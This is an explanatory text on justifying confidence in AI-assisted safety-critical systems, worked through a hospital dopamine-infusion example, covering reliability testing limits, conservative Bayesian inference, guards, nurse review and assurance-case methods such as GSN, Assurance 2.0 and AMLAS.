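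*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises four criteria for accepting a Lean proof of an important theorem. The formal statement must match a trusted one, the code must compile cleanly, the proof must be of exactly that statement, and an independent kernel must accept it. Software can do most of this, but somebody has to judge whether the trusted statement means what it should. Tan applies the same distinction to engineering, treating an engineer's approval of a formal version of a requirement as a recorded decision rather than a proof that the formal version is faithful.

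### What checks on the pump establish

Suppose the hospital limits dopamine to 1 to 20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and a program rejects any rate that would deliver a dose outside that range. For the 70 kg patient, this allows rates from about 2.6 to 52.5 mL/h, so the check stops the tenfold overdose at 131 mL/h. It proves that the dose is within the limits, but not that it is the dose the doctor intended. A system that proposed 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute whatever the doctor ordered would always pass, much as the sorting program that returns an empty list passes its check.

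Stricter checks leave less unverified. Each row of the table adds a check to those above it, then lists what the hospital would know and an error that could still get through. The correct rate is 13.1 mL/h in every row.

| Check added | What acceptance establishes | Wrong rate it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Dose is within the limits | The recorded weight and concentration give a dose from 1 to 20 | 26.3 mL/h, double the ordered dose |
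| Rate matches the formula | The rate follows from the recorded dose, weight and concentration | 39.4 mL/h, if the system reads a handwritten 5 as 15 |
| Doctor confirms the recorded dose | The dose in the record is the one the doctor wants | 28.9 mL/h, if the record gives a weight of 154 lb as 154 kg |

The formula check saves no work because the program must calculate the rate itself. Checking is most useful when it is much easier than producing the answer, as it is for a two-colouring or a long proof.

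No program can compare the recorded dose with the doctor's intention, because it has only the record. If the doctor confirms the dose on the screen, the hospital has evidence about the intention, although a tired doctor may confirm a wrong number. Only a separate check of the inputs would reveal the error in the last row, the mix-up of pounds and kilograms. Tan makes every guarantee conditional on valid inputs, including their units and origin.

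### Sorting outputs before acting on them

Before it automates anything, the hospital can sort the system's outputs by how much of the specification a sound checker covers.

An output is fully checkable if the checker covers all of it. Dividing five drugs between two tubes is an example, provided that the list of reacting pairs is right. The system can act on any division that the checker accepts, even if the model that proposed it is usually wrong.

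A model's reading of a handwritten dose is partly checkable. A program can confirm that the reading is a number with a valid unit and lies within the limits for the drug, but not that it matches what the doctor wrote. The hospital can automatically reject readings that fail these checks, but it needs other evidence for those that pass, such as the doctor's confirmation or a measured error rate. Other outputs are partly checkable because only one of the possible answers comes with evidence that a program can check. If a model plans a porter's round that visits every ward exactly once, a program can check the route. If the model answers that no such round exists, the hospital may have no practical way to confirm it.

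A doctor cannot verify a model's recommendation to give a patient dopamine instead of another drug before acting on it. The patient's blood pressure an hour later will provide some evidence, but the doctor has to decide before then. The hospital can treat the recommendation as advice to the doctor, who makes the decision, but cannot claim to have verified it.

Engineers can sometimes make an output easier to check. If doctors type their doses into a form with fixed units, the system no longer has to read handwriting. Engineers can often rewrite a program that returns only "yes" or "no" so that it also returns a witness. Splitting a task helps too, because engineers can then check the other parts even if one is difficult.

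In Tan's case study of an aircraft wing part, an AI-written program that defined the part's shape passed all 23 exact checks, so the engineers used it in the analysis. The calculated stresses looked acceptable. But such calculations divide a part into small pieces, and engineers have to show that the results hardly change when they make the pieces smaller. That evidence was insufficient for some of the stress criteria, so the workflow referred those criteria to engineers for judgement instead of counting the favourable numbers as a pass.

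## How safety engineers bound the failure rate of a whole system

A program can check the arithmetic of an infusion rate, but a patient can still receive an overdose because of a misread order, a wrong weight or a mislabelled bag. The hospital's target of at most one dangerous setting in 100,000 orders covers all of these errors. To show that a whole system meets such a target, safety engineers combine tests with evidence about how the developers built it, and add separate safeguards where that evidence is weak.

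### Reliability targets

The best-known target is for airliners. Under US certification guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the whole service life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that service life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a limit of roughly one such failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They think the requirement is reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

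IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic and software systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which sets a limit on dangerous failures. For systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is on the probability of a dangerous failure per demand, meaning each time the system has to act. For systems in frequent or continuous use, the limit is on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

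| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |

The per-demand column applies only to functions needed no more than once a year, so it doesn't cover the hospital's system, even though the target of one in 100,000 orders looks stricter than SIL 4. At 200 orders a day, the target allows about eight dangerous settings in 100,000 hours, which is too many even for SIL 1. Medical devices have their own standards, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

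To claim a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508, developers follow a list of recommended practices that become more demanding as the level rises. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4, although it acknowledges elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still did not agree on what following the practices for a given level proves about a system's reliability.

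### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest targets

Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and we know nothing else about it. If failures occur at a constant average rate, Littlewood and Strigini show that

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first have to observe a billion of them, which would take about 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

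If the hospital completed the 300,000 error-free orders that its target requires, the same formula would give it about an 80% chance of completing the next year's 73,000 orders without a dangerous setting.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would run for ten billion hours on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years to produce the first failure, and engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

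They also asked whether engineers could save time by finding and fixing bugs and then extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear early. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability by less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

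Testing takes much less time for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that receives one input a month but can be tested on one in a tenth of a second. It could reach the aviation target after 16 days of testing. The hospital could also test its model much faster than it receives orders. It would wait more than four years for 300,000 real orders, but ten copies of the model, each taking three seconds per order, could process that many test orders in about 25 hours.

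Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a target like the hospital's. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubts were now about the test equipment and how engineers decide whether each result is right.

### What a valid statistical test requires

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a valid test requires engineers to know the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system meets in real use, and to draw test cases from it at random. Trying the system on whatever orders come to mind isn't random sampling. The test must also reproduce the real environment, which for the hospital includes the scanner, the patient database and the network.

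The procedure for marking each result must be correct too. If the hospital's markers overlooked half of all dangerous rates, a test with no recorded errors would bound only the rate of errors they notice, and the true error rate could be twice the bound. Finally, the future has to resemble the past. Engineers need to rule out effects that build up over time, such as memory that slowly fills, and account for software updates and new security threats.

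Ordinary AI benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to compare models, rarely meet these conditions. Their designers often choose questions because they are difficult or because they are easy to mark, rather than to match how often users ask them. A typical score also gives a harmless error and a lethal one the same weight. In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, the usual methods of benchmarking and testing AI systems are not statistically valid and cannot provide assurance.

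Benchmarks are also small compared with the targets. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, treat a score as evidence about an unknown success rate. With r correct answers and s wrong ones, and no earlier opinion about the rate, the expected success rate is

(r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

A model that answered all 500 questions of a benchmark correctly would have an expected success rate of 501 ÷ 502, which leaves an expected error rate of about 0.2%. If all those errors were dangerous, that rate would be 200 times the hospital's target.

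Even this estimate assumes that the benchmark represents real use. Herd and Burton give the example of a vision model that detects pedestrians with 99% accuracy on a test set. Its real accuracy may differ if the test data are poor or the developers misunderstood road conditions. In their experiments, single scores tended to overestimate performance.

A good benchmark can still help a hospital choose between two models. Where harm is less serious, a proper statistical test may be enough on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this for some uses of AI with modest targets, provided engineers justify the assumptions behind the test.

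### Conservative Bayesian inference

Airlines operate aircraft whose critical software has had less than 115,000 years of testing. The even bet applies only when engineers know nothing about a system except its test results. Aviation engineers also examine the software's requirements, design and code, which gives them some confidence that it contains no dangerous faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with a record of operation without failures.

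Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start with an assessor's probability f that the software is free of dangerous faults. If it is, it will never fail dangerously. If it isn't, it fails with some unknown probability q on each demand. After n demands without a failure, the chance of another m without one is

[f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ]

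The assessor doesn't have to estimate q, because the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of future success. If q were very high, the software would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record would be strong evidence that it has no faults. If q were tiny, a fault would be unlikely to cause a failure. The worst case lies in between, where q is low enough for a fault to escape the tests but high enough for it to cause a failure later.

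For example, suppose f is 50% and the software has handled 1,000 demands without failure. The worst case over the next 1,000 demands is a fault that causes a failure about once in 1,100 demands. In that case, the chance of no failure is 83%, compared with 50% for an assessor who started with no information. The table gives the worst-case results for other starting points.

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Chance of as many demands again without failure | Chance of ten times as many |
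|---|---|---|
| No prior information | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |

The last column shows how much prior confidence can strengthen the evidence from a test. With 95% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, 10,000 hours without failure are good evidence that it will run for another 100,000 hours without failure. Without that prior confidence, the same test would give only a 9% chance of this.

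Engineers can extend the prediction in stages, a process called bootstrapping. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might amount to only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million. Regulators initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this policy for self-driving vehicles, in which operators expand their use as the conservative prediction improves.

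Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that starts only from tests and accumulated experience. He accepts bootstrapping if the operator has justified prior confidence, but points out that early users take a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the risk and reply that the process is ethical if the initial risk is tolerable.

The prior has to be strong and well supported, because a cautious assessor with little prior confidence needs more testing than usual. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two ways to justify a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. An assessor who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who commits only to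 a few broad features of that belief, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs about 39,000 to 47,000.

A single dangerous failure can also undo the argument, because it proves that the software has a fault and so reduces f to zero. If the assessor has no other justified belief about the failure rate, the worst-case prediction is that the software will certainly fail on future demands. Related tests can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) is an attempt to include doubt about independence in the assessment.

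### Why the prior is hard to justify for a learned model

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of evidence that software has no faults. One is a record of similar products from the same organisation that have proved fault-free. The other is a verification process that experience has shown to catch nearly all faults.

Even a good record gives limited confidence in a development method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and we had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes in a row would give 11 ÷ 12, or about 92%. This assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

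Neither kind of evidence is currently available for a language model. No developer has a series of earlier language models that turned out to be error-free. Verification usually depends on understanding why a component behaves as it does, and engineers don't yet understand this about language models. Bloomfield and Rushby consider whether careful choice of training data could make up for the missing evidence. For instance, a developer could remove race from the data to prevent racial bias, but the model might use postcodes instead. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model also can't choose the training data.

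A more basic problem arises if the hospital's tests show that the model proposes a dangerous rate for one order in 1,000. The hospital then knows that the model isn't fault-free, and no amount of careful development can restore the prior probability that it is.

An assessor could start from the weaker belief that failures are very rare. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this idea to self-driving vehicles that move to a new environment. In its example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence that the vehicle is safe enough. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new environment, confidence is about 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it to about 90%, if the assessor is fairly sure that the new environment is no harder than the old one. Most of the final confidence comes from the initial 80%, and an assessor of a language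 model would have to justify such a starting figure.

### Relying on guards or assuring the model itself

Engineers disagree about what to do when they can't justify strong prior confidence in a model. Bloomfield and Rushby favour what they call the dependability perspective. They would trust the model as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are separate components that block or replace unsafe outputs while the system runs. A guard can be a short conventional program that engineers know how to assure.

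One example is a drone that has to stay within a fixed block of airspace. An AI system may fly it, but a conventional navigation system checks its position and takes over if it approaches the boundary. Nuclear plants use several layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if they go further. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, and the other layers make sure it rarely has to act.

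This approach is much harder to apply when the guard needs AI to recognise danger. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but over the next few seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications could have made the same mistake. A simpler guard might brake for every large object ahead, but it would also brake for harmless ones, and avoiding some accidents requires something other than braking.

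Supporters of the other position, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, try to justify confidence in the model itself through training, testing and analysis. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier will be wrong on a random input from real use. The principle is to divide the possible inputs into small regions and add up their contributions:

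P(wrong) = Σ P(input falls in region) × P(model is wrong in that region)

The first factor comes from the operational profile and the second from robustness tests, which measure how often small changes to an input lead to a wrong answer. If 2% of the hospital's orders were for children and the model were wrong on 2% of those, they would contribute 0.04 percentage points to the overall error rate. The method gives an estimate with confidence bounds that engineers can use in a safety case, and shows which regions need more work. Dong and colleagues tried it on underwater and ground vehicles, among other cases, but in 2022 they still described testing learned components against an operational profile as being at an early stage.

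The main argument for assuring the model is that some tasks have no adequate guard. Nobody can write a short program to recognise every pedestrian or work out what a doctor meant by an illegible dose. A very reliable model also makes fewer demands on any guard there is. Against this, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a robust model can still be inaccurate, since it can give the same wrong answer to every version of an image. They also think people who take this approach often underestimate the possible harm and the confidence needed to rule it out.

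They see the two positions as ends of a spectrum, and the hospital can use both. It can rely on a guard for the calculation, but for handwritten doses it must either trust the model to some extent or ask a person.

### The arithmetic of a guard

The benefit of a guard depends on how often it misses the model's dangerous errors:

P(dangerous setting) = P(model proposes a dangerous rate) × P(guard misses it, given that the model proposed it)

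Suppose the model proposes a dangerous rate for one order in 1,000. The hospital uses its range check on dopamine doses as a guard. Engineers test the guard by changing random digits in correct rates, and find that it misses one in 100 of the dangerous rates this produces. If it missed the same share of the model's own errors, one order in 100,000 would lead to a dangerous setting, which just meets the target.

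But the model doesn't change digits at random. Many of its errors might come from misread handwriting, such as reading a dose of 5 as 15, which the range check accepts. If the guard misses 20% of the dangerous rates that the model actually proposes, one order in 5,000 leads to a dangerous setting. The hospital would have about 15 dangerous settings a year, when it expected fewer than one.

The hospital can measure the guard on the model's real errors, but this saves almost no testing. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than 1% of those errors, the hospital needs 299 dangerous rates from the model, and the guard has to catch every one. The model produces one dangerous rate in every 1,000 orders, so collecting 299 takes about 299,000 orders, practically the same number as testing the model and guard together.

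An argument about the guard's design can reduce the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Rushby developed a method for guards that may be perfect, meaning that they would never miss a dangerous output. Whether the guard is perfect is fixed, so it can't vary from order to order along with the model's errors. If the assessor puts the chance that the guard has a fault at 1%, the expected rate of dangerous settings is at most 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 100, or 1 in 100,000. This bound assumes the worst case, in which a faulty guard misses every dangerous output.

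The result is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. There is a 99% chance that the guard blocks every dangerous rate and a 1% chance that up to one order in 1,000 leads to harm. The assessor also has to consider whether a guard that works exactly as programmed would block every dangerous rate. The range check could be free of programming errors and still accept the misread dose of 15. A program that recalculates the rate from a typed dose, a verified weight and a verified concentration is a much better candidate for a perfect guard.

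Guards also produce false alarms. If the hospital's guard stopped 2% of safe rates, it would hold about four safe orders a day, but the model would propose a dangerous rate only about once every five days. More than 95% of the alarms would be false, and every held order delays treatment. If staff learned to ignore the alarms, the guard would provide little protection.

### Human review as a guard

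A nurse who reviews each rate before starting the pump is also a guard, and the hospital should ask how many of the model's dangerous rates the nurse would miss. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. Such excessive trust is called automation bias.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the detection rate was low: participants rejected only 42% to 53% of the wrong answers to exam problems. A nurse knows more about infusion rates than those participants knew about the exam problems, and can recalculate the rate. But half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so the participants had good reason to be suspicious.

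On the ward, dangerous rates would be much rarer. If the range check let through about 15 a year and the hospital had 100 nurses, each nurse would see one about every seven years. After thousands of correct rates, a busy nurse might understandably glance at the screen and press start.

The table combines the range check with each of two assumptions about the nurses. The first is that they miss half of the dangerous rates that pass the check, roughly as people did in the experiment. The second is that they miss 90%, because every rate that passes is within the normal range and looks ordinary.

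| Safeguards | Dangerous settings | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 orders | 73 |
| Range check | 1 in 5,000 | 15 |
| Range check, and nurses who miss half of the rest | 1 in 10,000 | 7 |
| Range check, and nurses who miss 90% of the rest | about 1 in 5,600 | 13 |

Nurse review would prevent some overdoses in either case, but neither combination meets the target of one in 100,000. To meet the target, the nurses would have to miss no more than 5% of the dangerous rates that get past the range check.

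People can also hold on to a mistaken belief when they have the information to correct it. In 1989, the left engine of a British Midland airliner failed near Kegworth in England, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the aircraft, in which smoke would have suggested a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down. Several instruments showed that the fault was on the left, but the pilots did not change their minds, and 47 people died in the crash. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an AI assistant in such a cockpit should identify the pilots' mistaken belief and direct them to the instruments that contradict it. More simply, the hospital's screen could show an image of the handwritten order next to the dose that the model read.

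The hospital can measure how well its nurses detect errors by planting dangerous rates in simulated orders, away from patients. If nurses caught 45 of 50 planted errors, the observed miss rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. Engineers should choose errors that the range check accepts, because only those would reach a nurse. They should also plant few errors among many correct rates, because nurses who expect frequent errors will check more carefully than they do on the ward.

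## How an assurance case turns evidence into justified confidence

By now the hospital could have a proof that a program calculates rates correctly, a test of how often the model misreads handwriting, and a measured miss rate for its nurses. None of these alone shows that patients are safe. An assurance case (the broader term for a safety case, since the method also works for properties such as security) sets out how the evidence supports that claim and where the support might fail.

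### Two notations for an argument

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) form, an argument links each claim to narrower claims or directly to evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions" (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025, *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*).

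GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Part of the hospital's case might read:

- **Goal:** At most one dopamine order in 100,000 leads to a dangerous setting.
- **Context:** Orders for patients on the hospital's own wards.
- **Strategy:** Argue separately about the inputs and the calculation.
- **Subgoal:** Every rate that reaches the pump matches the formula.
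- **Solution:** The proof about the checking program.
- **Assumption:** The pump runs at the rate on its screen.

Another symbol marks a goal that nobody has supported yet, so a reader can see the gaps. Engineers can save effort by reusing an argument from an earlier safety case, but inappropriate reuse can be dangerous. To reduce this risk, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit patterns, which capture the structure of a good argument and leave blanks for the details of each system.

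Hafver and colleagues prefer CAE because GSN does not officially let engineers expand a justification into its own argument. This matters because the justification for a step in the argument is often the weakest part of a case.

### From a measurement to what it shows

Assurance 2.0, the stricter style of safety case that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, allows only a few kinds of step. An engineer can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, split it into parts, or calculate a value from other values. Each step should be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if everything below it is true. A "sideclaim" states the conditions under which the step is valid, and it needs support like any other claim.

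Evidence enters the argument in two stages, first as a measured claim about what the evidence is, then as a useful claim about what it means for the system. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the measured claim is that tests exercise a specified share of a program's code. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, which could be hazardous if a fault activated it. The sideclaim is that engineers measured the code the computer runs rather than the source text.

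For the hospital, the measured claim might be that markers found no dangerous setting in 300,000 test orders. The useful claim is that fewer than one real order in 100,000 leads to a dangerous setting. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, sets out what must hold for the first kind of claim to support the second. The test must be able to reveal the relevant faults, its score must relate to safety, its cases must represent real use, and its results must extend to inputs that nobody tested.

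They illustrate the problem using a network that detects pedestrians. Some of its internal channels responded mainly to the lower half of the body. On 383 street images, these channels were active in more than 80% of cases when that half was visible, but in 25% or fewer when the researchers masked it. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence. Similarly, the hospital's count of zero errors could hide a weakness with children's orders if the test contained few of them.

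Bloomfield and Rushby assess how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one by taking the logarithm of its evidential weight. In an illustration with invented probabilities, software passes its tests 98.5% of the time if it is correct and 33% of the time if it is not, so a pass has a weight of about 3. The weight is low partly because the procedure for marking the results is unreliable. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is testable, which improves the marking, the figures become 99.5% and 13%, and the weight rises to about 7.5 without any more tests.

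### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. For example, "the markers may have overlooked misread doses" is a defeater for the hospital's test result. Engineers can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system so that it no longer applies, or narrow the claim.

Assurance 2.0 sets the standard of indefeasibility, which means that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This standard is weaker than certainty, so some doubts can remain if engineers show that they pose negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also count these doubts, because ten minor warnings from a program that analyses code might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

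What counts as "credible" is a matter of judgement, and developers may not see the flaws in their own systems. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that people outside the company examine the case specifically to find flaws.

### Two arguments for the pump

Suppose an engineer argues from fluent output and reported confidence:

1. The output gives a rate in the right unit, with a clear calculation.
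2. The model reports 97% confidence in the rate.
3. Rates with these two features are safe to use.

Therefore the nurse may start the pump.

The first two statements are easy to confirm. Nearly all the defeaters apply to the third.

| Defeater | Can the hospital answer it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong rates may read as well as correct ones | No, it needs something to compare the rate with |
| The model may have misread the dose and then calculated without error | No, somebody has to look at the order again |
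| The reported 97% may be too high overall | Yes, by comparing it with marked orders and correcting it |
| It may be too high for children | Partly, if there are enough marked children's orders |
| The supplier may change the model | Yes, by fixing the version |
| Even a calibrated 97% leaves three wrong rates in 100 | No, not with a target of one dangerous setting in 100,000 |

The alternative is to argue from checks. The top claim is that at most one dopamine order in 100,000 leads to a dangerous setting, and it has four subclaims:

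- **Dose rules:** If the dose, weight and concentration are right, a rate that satisfies the rules is not dangerous. The evidence is a review by pharmacists and a comparison with past orders.
- **Checker:** The pump cannot start at a rate that breaks the rules. The evidence is a proof about the checking program and tests of its connection to the pump.
- **Inputs:** Wrong doses, weights or concentrations lead to a dangerous setting in at most one order in 100,000. The evidence is a representative test of the whole process, including the staff.
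- **Monitoring:** The hospital will notice changes that make the other evidence out of date, and will stop using the system if necessary.

| Defeater | Can the hospital answer it? |
|---|---|
| The rules may be wrong for some patients | Mostly, by setting separate limits and reviewing unusual cases |
| The checker may contain a bug | Yes, with a proof and a separately written second program |
| A weight may be in pounds | Yes, if the scales send each weight with its unit |
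| The model may read a 5 as 15 | Yes, if doctors type doses into a form instead |
| The test orders may be neater than real ones | Yes, by sampling real orders, including those from nights |
| Doctors may confirm a wrong dose without looking | Partly, by planting errors in simulated orders |
| The orders may change after the tests | Partly, through monitoring |

This argument is also incomplete. The hospital can run 300,000 orders through a model in about a day, but doctors can't read and confirm that many doses so quickly. Until the hospital has enough evidence about the doctors, it should claim a higher failure rate or restrict the system to orders where a pharmacist also checks the inputs.

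Monitoring can also be slow to reveal a problem. If dangerous settings became ten times as common as the target allows, the first one would still take 50 days on average to appear. The hospital would do better to watch for earlier signs, such as a rise in the share of rates that the checker rejects or of doses that doctors correct.

The remaining doubts in the checking argument are about things the hospital can measure or redesign. The doubts in the argument from fluency and confidence affect the step from the model's output to a safe rate, and only adding the checks can repair that step. The hospital could still use reported confidence to send uncertain readings to a pharmacist, but the case would then need evidence of how many misread doses this catches.

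### Combining confidence across subclaims

An assessor who has some confidence in each subclaim may want a figure for the top claim. The calculation depends on how the subclaims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with three subclaims that have confidence values of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, with unknown dependence | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | at least 55% |
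| All must hold, and they are independent | Product of the three values | 61% |
| Each depends on the one before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the same claim, with complete overlap | Highest value | 90% |
| Each supports the same claim, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The 0.89 and 0.95 in the third row are the assessor's confidence in the later subclaims if the earlier ones are true.

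All four subclaims in the hospital's checking argument must hold. If the assessor is 95% confident in each, multiplying these figures gives about 81% confidence that all four hold, and the more cautious calculation gives 80%. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks and found that 95% confidence in its main claim required about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. They doubt that assessors could achieve this, particularly for judgements about future events.

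Separate support for the same claim can increase confidence in it. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, tests give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. They then multiply that confidence by their 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are independent and adequate, and get about 89.5%.

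The 89.5% is lower than the 95% from the tests alone, even though the extra analysis did not count against the claim. This is because the multiplication leaves out any confidence the tests justify when the sideclaim is false. If the tests still justified 95% confidence in those cases, the total would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. An assessor should therefore treat the 89.5% as a cautious lower figure.

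### Objections to the numbers

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and constructed cases where the results were implausible. In one, a claim has two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If engineers split the stronger subclaim into ten parts and keep 95% for each, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. In another, the calculated confidence does not reveal a very weak subclaim because the 19 others are strong.

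Bloomfield and Rushby reply that each part of a divided test would justify less confidence than the whole. They also calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, and a very weak subclaim would have failed that assessment. This deals with the extreme cases, but an average can still mislead. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the system is safe for adults and 50% confident that it is safe for children, who account for 2% of orders. The average weighted by orders is about 94%. That might describe confidence about one randomly chosen order, but the probability that the system is safe for both groups can't exceed 50%.

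Hafver and colleagues object that a number does not show how much knowledge supports it. They would mark each claim true, false or uncertain. To call a claim true or false, an assessor needs consistent and representative evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trustworthy source and a recognised method. If the justification for a step is uncertain or false, the claim that step supports becomes uncertain, however good the other evidence is.

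Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. It did as well as experts who looked at the same pictures. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real structure. Nobody had answered this defeater, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection stayed uncertain. The method doesn't help a manager choose between two uncertain cases, and Hafver and colleagues had not yet tested it on real cases.

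Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood a "fair chance" of success differently, and the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about its seals. A sensible use of the numbers is to vary them and see which subclaim matters most.

The source of the numbers also matters. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them reproducible with a version of the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates, using language models in place of the experts. The safety case then relies again on confidence reported by a model, this time about the argument instead of an infusion rate. Reproducible estimates can all be wrong in the same direction, so an assessor would need to know how often such estimates had been right before.

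### AMLAS and the place of calibration evidence

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component. Paterson and colleagues describe six stages, each with an argument pattern. They do not give calibration a stage of its own, but evidence about it could enter at several points:

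| Stage | What engineers do | Possible calibration evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Derive the component's safety requirements from the system's hazards | A reason why the system needs a confidence score |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for the model | A limit on errors above a confidence threshold |
| 3. Data | Collect data for development, internal tests and verification | Marked orders from each important group |
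| 4. Learning | Train and select a model | A record of how engineers adjusted its confidence |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that its developers have not used | Calibration and error rates, by group |
| 6. Deployment | Test the installed component and monitor it | Checks that the confidence remains valid |

Paterson and colleagues follow a stop-sign detector through these stages. One safety requirement is to detect a stop sign in the right place in 95% of video frames when the vehicle is within 80 metres of the sign. The engineers turn this and two other requirements into a minimum score on a standard measure of detection accuracy. They must then show that a detector with that score would meet the original requirements.

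Testers may deliberately include more difficult cases in the verification data than occur in ordinary use, such as partly hidden signs in fog. This helps find faults, but a calibration error measured on those data would not represent ordinary use. A hospital that wanted to measure calibration as well as find faults would need a separate sample with the normal mix of orders.

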